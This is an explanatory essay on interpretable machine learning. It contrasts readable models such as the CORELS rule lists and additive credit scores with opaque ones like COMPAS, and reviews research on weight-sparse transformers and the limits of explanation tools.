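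A second opaque tool can make it easier to judge whether a model is flawed. If 5% of models are flawed, and a tool catches 80% of flawed models and raises false alarms on 10% of sound ones, a warning from that tool raises the probability of a flaw to 30%. A warning from a second, equally accurate tool raises it to 77% if the two tools' errors are independent. If the second tool always makes the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 30%. Two tools trained on the same data, or on explanations written by the same language model, may be closer to the second case.

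Whether the tool does harm also depends on whether its user drops other checks. Suppose an auditor who tests by hand misses 10% of flaws, or 5 of the 50. If she adds the tool and still tests every model by hand, she misses only 1, assuming the two methods' misses are independent. If she stops testing the models that the tool passes, she misses 10.

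## Building models that need less explaining

An auditor who can read the model itself doesn't need an explanation tool and can't be misled by one. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin therefore recommends readable models, whose calculations serve as their own explanations.

### Three rules against 130 questions

Her main example predicts whether a defendant will be charged with a new crime within two years. A program called CORELS derived it from records in Broward County, Florida:

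1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared such lists with COMPAS on 6,907 defendants. They split the records into ten parts, learned a list from nine of them and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this for every part. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by almost two points between parts, so the difference is negligible. (The ten lists were similar but not identical. Some used the ages 21 to 22 in the second rule, for example.)

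COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% for a model with three inputs.

Anyone can find faults in the list without running it. For example, it predicts no new charge for a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences, but predicts one for a 21-year-old woman with the same record. Both methods are wrong about a third of the time and wrongly flag black defendants much more often than white ones. The list doesn't use race, so its gap has to come from age, sex and prior offences, and people can argue about whether those inputs are fair.

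COMPAS seems to be more secret than complicated, so we can learn little about complex models from matching its accuracy. But Angelino and colleagues also matched the accuracy of random forests on these data.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to correct the predictions for at least 0.5% of the training records, or about 31 defendants. The program had 122 candidate conditions, which can form about 25 billion ordered lists of five rules. It drops the beginning of a list as soon as it can prove that no continuation will beat the best list so far. According to Rudin, the program took less than a minute to find the best list for Broward County and prove that it was the best.

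### Why a simple model may exist

In Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Breiman borrowed the title for cases where very different models fit the same data about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose training error is below a chosen threshold. If f* is the best model, L is the error and ε is a small margin, a model f belongs to the set when

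L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, this set of good models contains simple ones. Models can be pictured as points on a map, with those that give similar outputs close together. If every point on the map is within a mile of a simple model, and the good models fill a circle with a radius of one mile, then the simple model nearest the circle's centre must be one of the good models.

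Noise in the outcomes makes the circle larger. Suppose two lending models disagree about 100 of 10,000 applicants. If the inputs fully determine who repays and the first model is right about all 100, the second is one percentage point less accurate. If 55 of the 100 repay, more or less by chance, a model that approves them all is right 55 times and one that refuses them all is right 45 times. The difference in accuracy is then only 0.1 points. (For those 100 applicants, the choice between two almost equally accurate models still decides whether they get a loan.)

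In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) gives two conditions for the argument. The outcomes must be noisy enough, and simple models must be able to approximate complex ones well. She excludes image recognition and language because she considers their answers fixed, just as a picture of a chair always shows a chair. This is less convincing for language models, since the next token in a text is never fully predictable. The second condition is probably the bigger obstacle for them, because no known class of readable models comes close to what they compute.

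An analyst can get a rough idea of whether the Rashomon set is large by running several very different algorithms on her data. If they all do about equally well, the set is probably large. She still has to find a simple model, which can be a hard search problem, and even that model may be too long to read.

### One curve per input

Rule lists turn every input into a yes-or-no condition. A generalised additive model keeps the numbers and gives each input its own curve:

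s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The formula from the credit score then converts the sum s into a probability. In the three-weight credit score, every late payment lowers the score by 0.8 points. A curve could instead subtract 0.8 for the first late payment, 0.5 for the second and almost nothing after the fifth. The applicant with six-year-old accounts, two late payments and 40% of her credit in use would then score 1.8 − 1.3 − 0.8 = −0.3, which gives a 43% probability of repayment instead of 35%. Rudin's example is age in criminal justice. The risk of reoffending falls as people get older and then levels off, a pattern that a single weight can't represent.

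However, an additive model can't represent every combination of inputs. Suppose the repayment rate is 20% for applicants with neither a high income nor large savings, 50% for those with only a high income, 30% for those with only large savings and 90% for those with both. An additive model that gets the first three groups right predicts 63% for the last. Developers can add a small table for a pair of inputs, but 20 inputs make 190 pairs, and every added table makes the model harder to read.

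### How much accuracy readable models give up

Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and his grades for trees and forests reflected that. Rudin replies that Breiman was grading CART, a 1984 tree-building program that picks questions by rules of thumb. Newer programs search for the best small tree and can find accurate ones within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

She also cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO and commented on Breiman's paper in 2001. Hoadley's readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman called this an exception. In 2018, FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that readable and opaque models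 performed equally well on the competition data.

A readable model can also help its developers improve their data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in the records, and correcting these mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

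Most of this evidence comes from Rudin's own group or from a company that sells scorecards, and it covers few datasets. Rudin complains that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. This habit could bias comparisons towards readable models as easily as towards neural networks.

The belief in a trade-off may have discouraged people from looking for readable models. In 2016, the American defence research agency DARPA published a chart in which accuracy fell smoothly as explainability rose. Rudin points out that the chart wasn't based on any data. According to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), the research programme behind the chart brought post hoc tools into the mainstream, while readable designs became an afterthought.

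### When readable parts add up to too much

A list of 3,000 rules in the Broward County format would fail Lipton's test, because nobody could work through it in reasonable time. Each rule applies only to people who matched none of the earlier ones, so a reader has to take 1,999 other rules into account to know whom rule 2,000 affects.

Rudin suggests a format that avoids part of this problem. A lender could refuse a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of missed payments overall. The lender then needs to show a refused applicant only one condition that applied to her, and that explanation is exact. But if she fixes that condition, another may still disqualify her. An auditor checking whether the conditions together disadvantage women has to consider every condition.

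In other models, only the last step is readable. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, for instance a bird's head with the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It chooses the species using a weighted sum of the similarities, and it is about as accurate as the ordinary network it was built from. A reader can follow the sum but can't easily tell why two heads get a high similarity score, because a neural network computes the scores.

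### Language models with most weights set to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models themselves easier to read (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every table to zero. If a table has the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and the program keeps half, 0.9 and −0.7 remain. The share it keeps shrinks gradually during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is left. Each unit then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many units.

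The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while all other units were frozen at their average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.

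Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close its brackets incorrectly. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism, at least for that task.

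Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because AI chips are designed for tables full of nonzero numbers. If that ratio held at larger scale, a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Setting more weights to zero also makes a model of a given size less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times that many parameters. A year later, Barez and colleagues still list this limit on size and the extra computation as unsolved problems.

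Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to become as capable as frontier models. They tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one so that they could translate a change to a unit in the first into a change in the second. In one test, this made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. But a sparse model used this way is another replacement network, so an auditor still has to check how well it matches the original.

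### What later tests found

Even a sparse model needs a tool to extract its circuits, and that tool can be wrong. A 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the pruning program used to extract them also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The pruned model got more than 95% of these sentences right with only about 30 units.

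In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The pruning data contained only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun for the sex opposite the second person's. Pruning often produced circuits that used this shortcut, which fails when both people have the same sex. The full model handled 81% of those sentences correctly, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. The replication attributes this mismatch to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. The replication also replaced pruned units with zeros instead of their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful.

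Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights can be understood without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model describe the passages where its removal changed the predictions, and tested the description on new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. The sparse models did much better, but most of their remaining weights still have no short description that works.

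An approach that takes less compute limits how many units can be active instead of how many weights can be nonzero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 feed-forward units, but only the eight most active pass anything on for each token. Labels for these units predicted where they would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss. The sparse model needed eight times as many units to reach that loss. Nobody has shown that the method works for a model that does much more than tell simple stories.

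Small readable models can also be used to test explanation tools in cases where the correct answer is known. Korznikov's team applied a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder to one of their model's layers. The transcoder recovered the directions of the layer's units much better, with an average similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Which decisions need an unreadable model

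No readable model comes close to the best language models of late 2026, but Rudin argues that the highest-stakes decisions seldom need an opaque model. Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful inputs and noisy outcomes, which courts, lenders and hospitals often work with. She wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes decision that required a completely opaque model, despite working on many applications in healthcare, criminal justice and finance.

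She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model whenever a readable one performs equally well. A milder version would only require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. An auditor could then see how much more accurate the opaque model is, if at all.

The reply is weaker when the evidence is scans or free text, because a person or a program has to turn it into a table first. Suppose a bank has a language model read applicants' letters and fill in a column called "stable employment", which a readable score then uses. The score can show exactly how many points an applicant lost on that column, but not why the language model classified her job as unstable.
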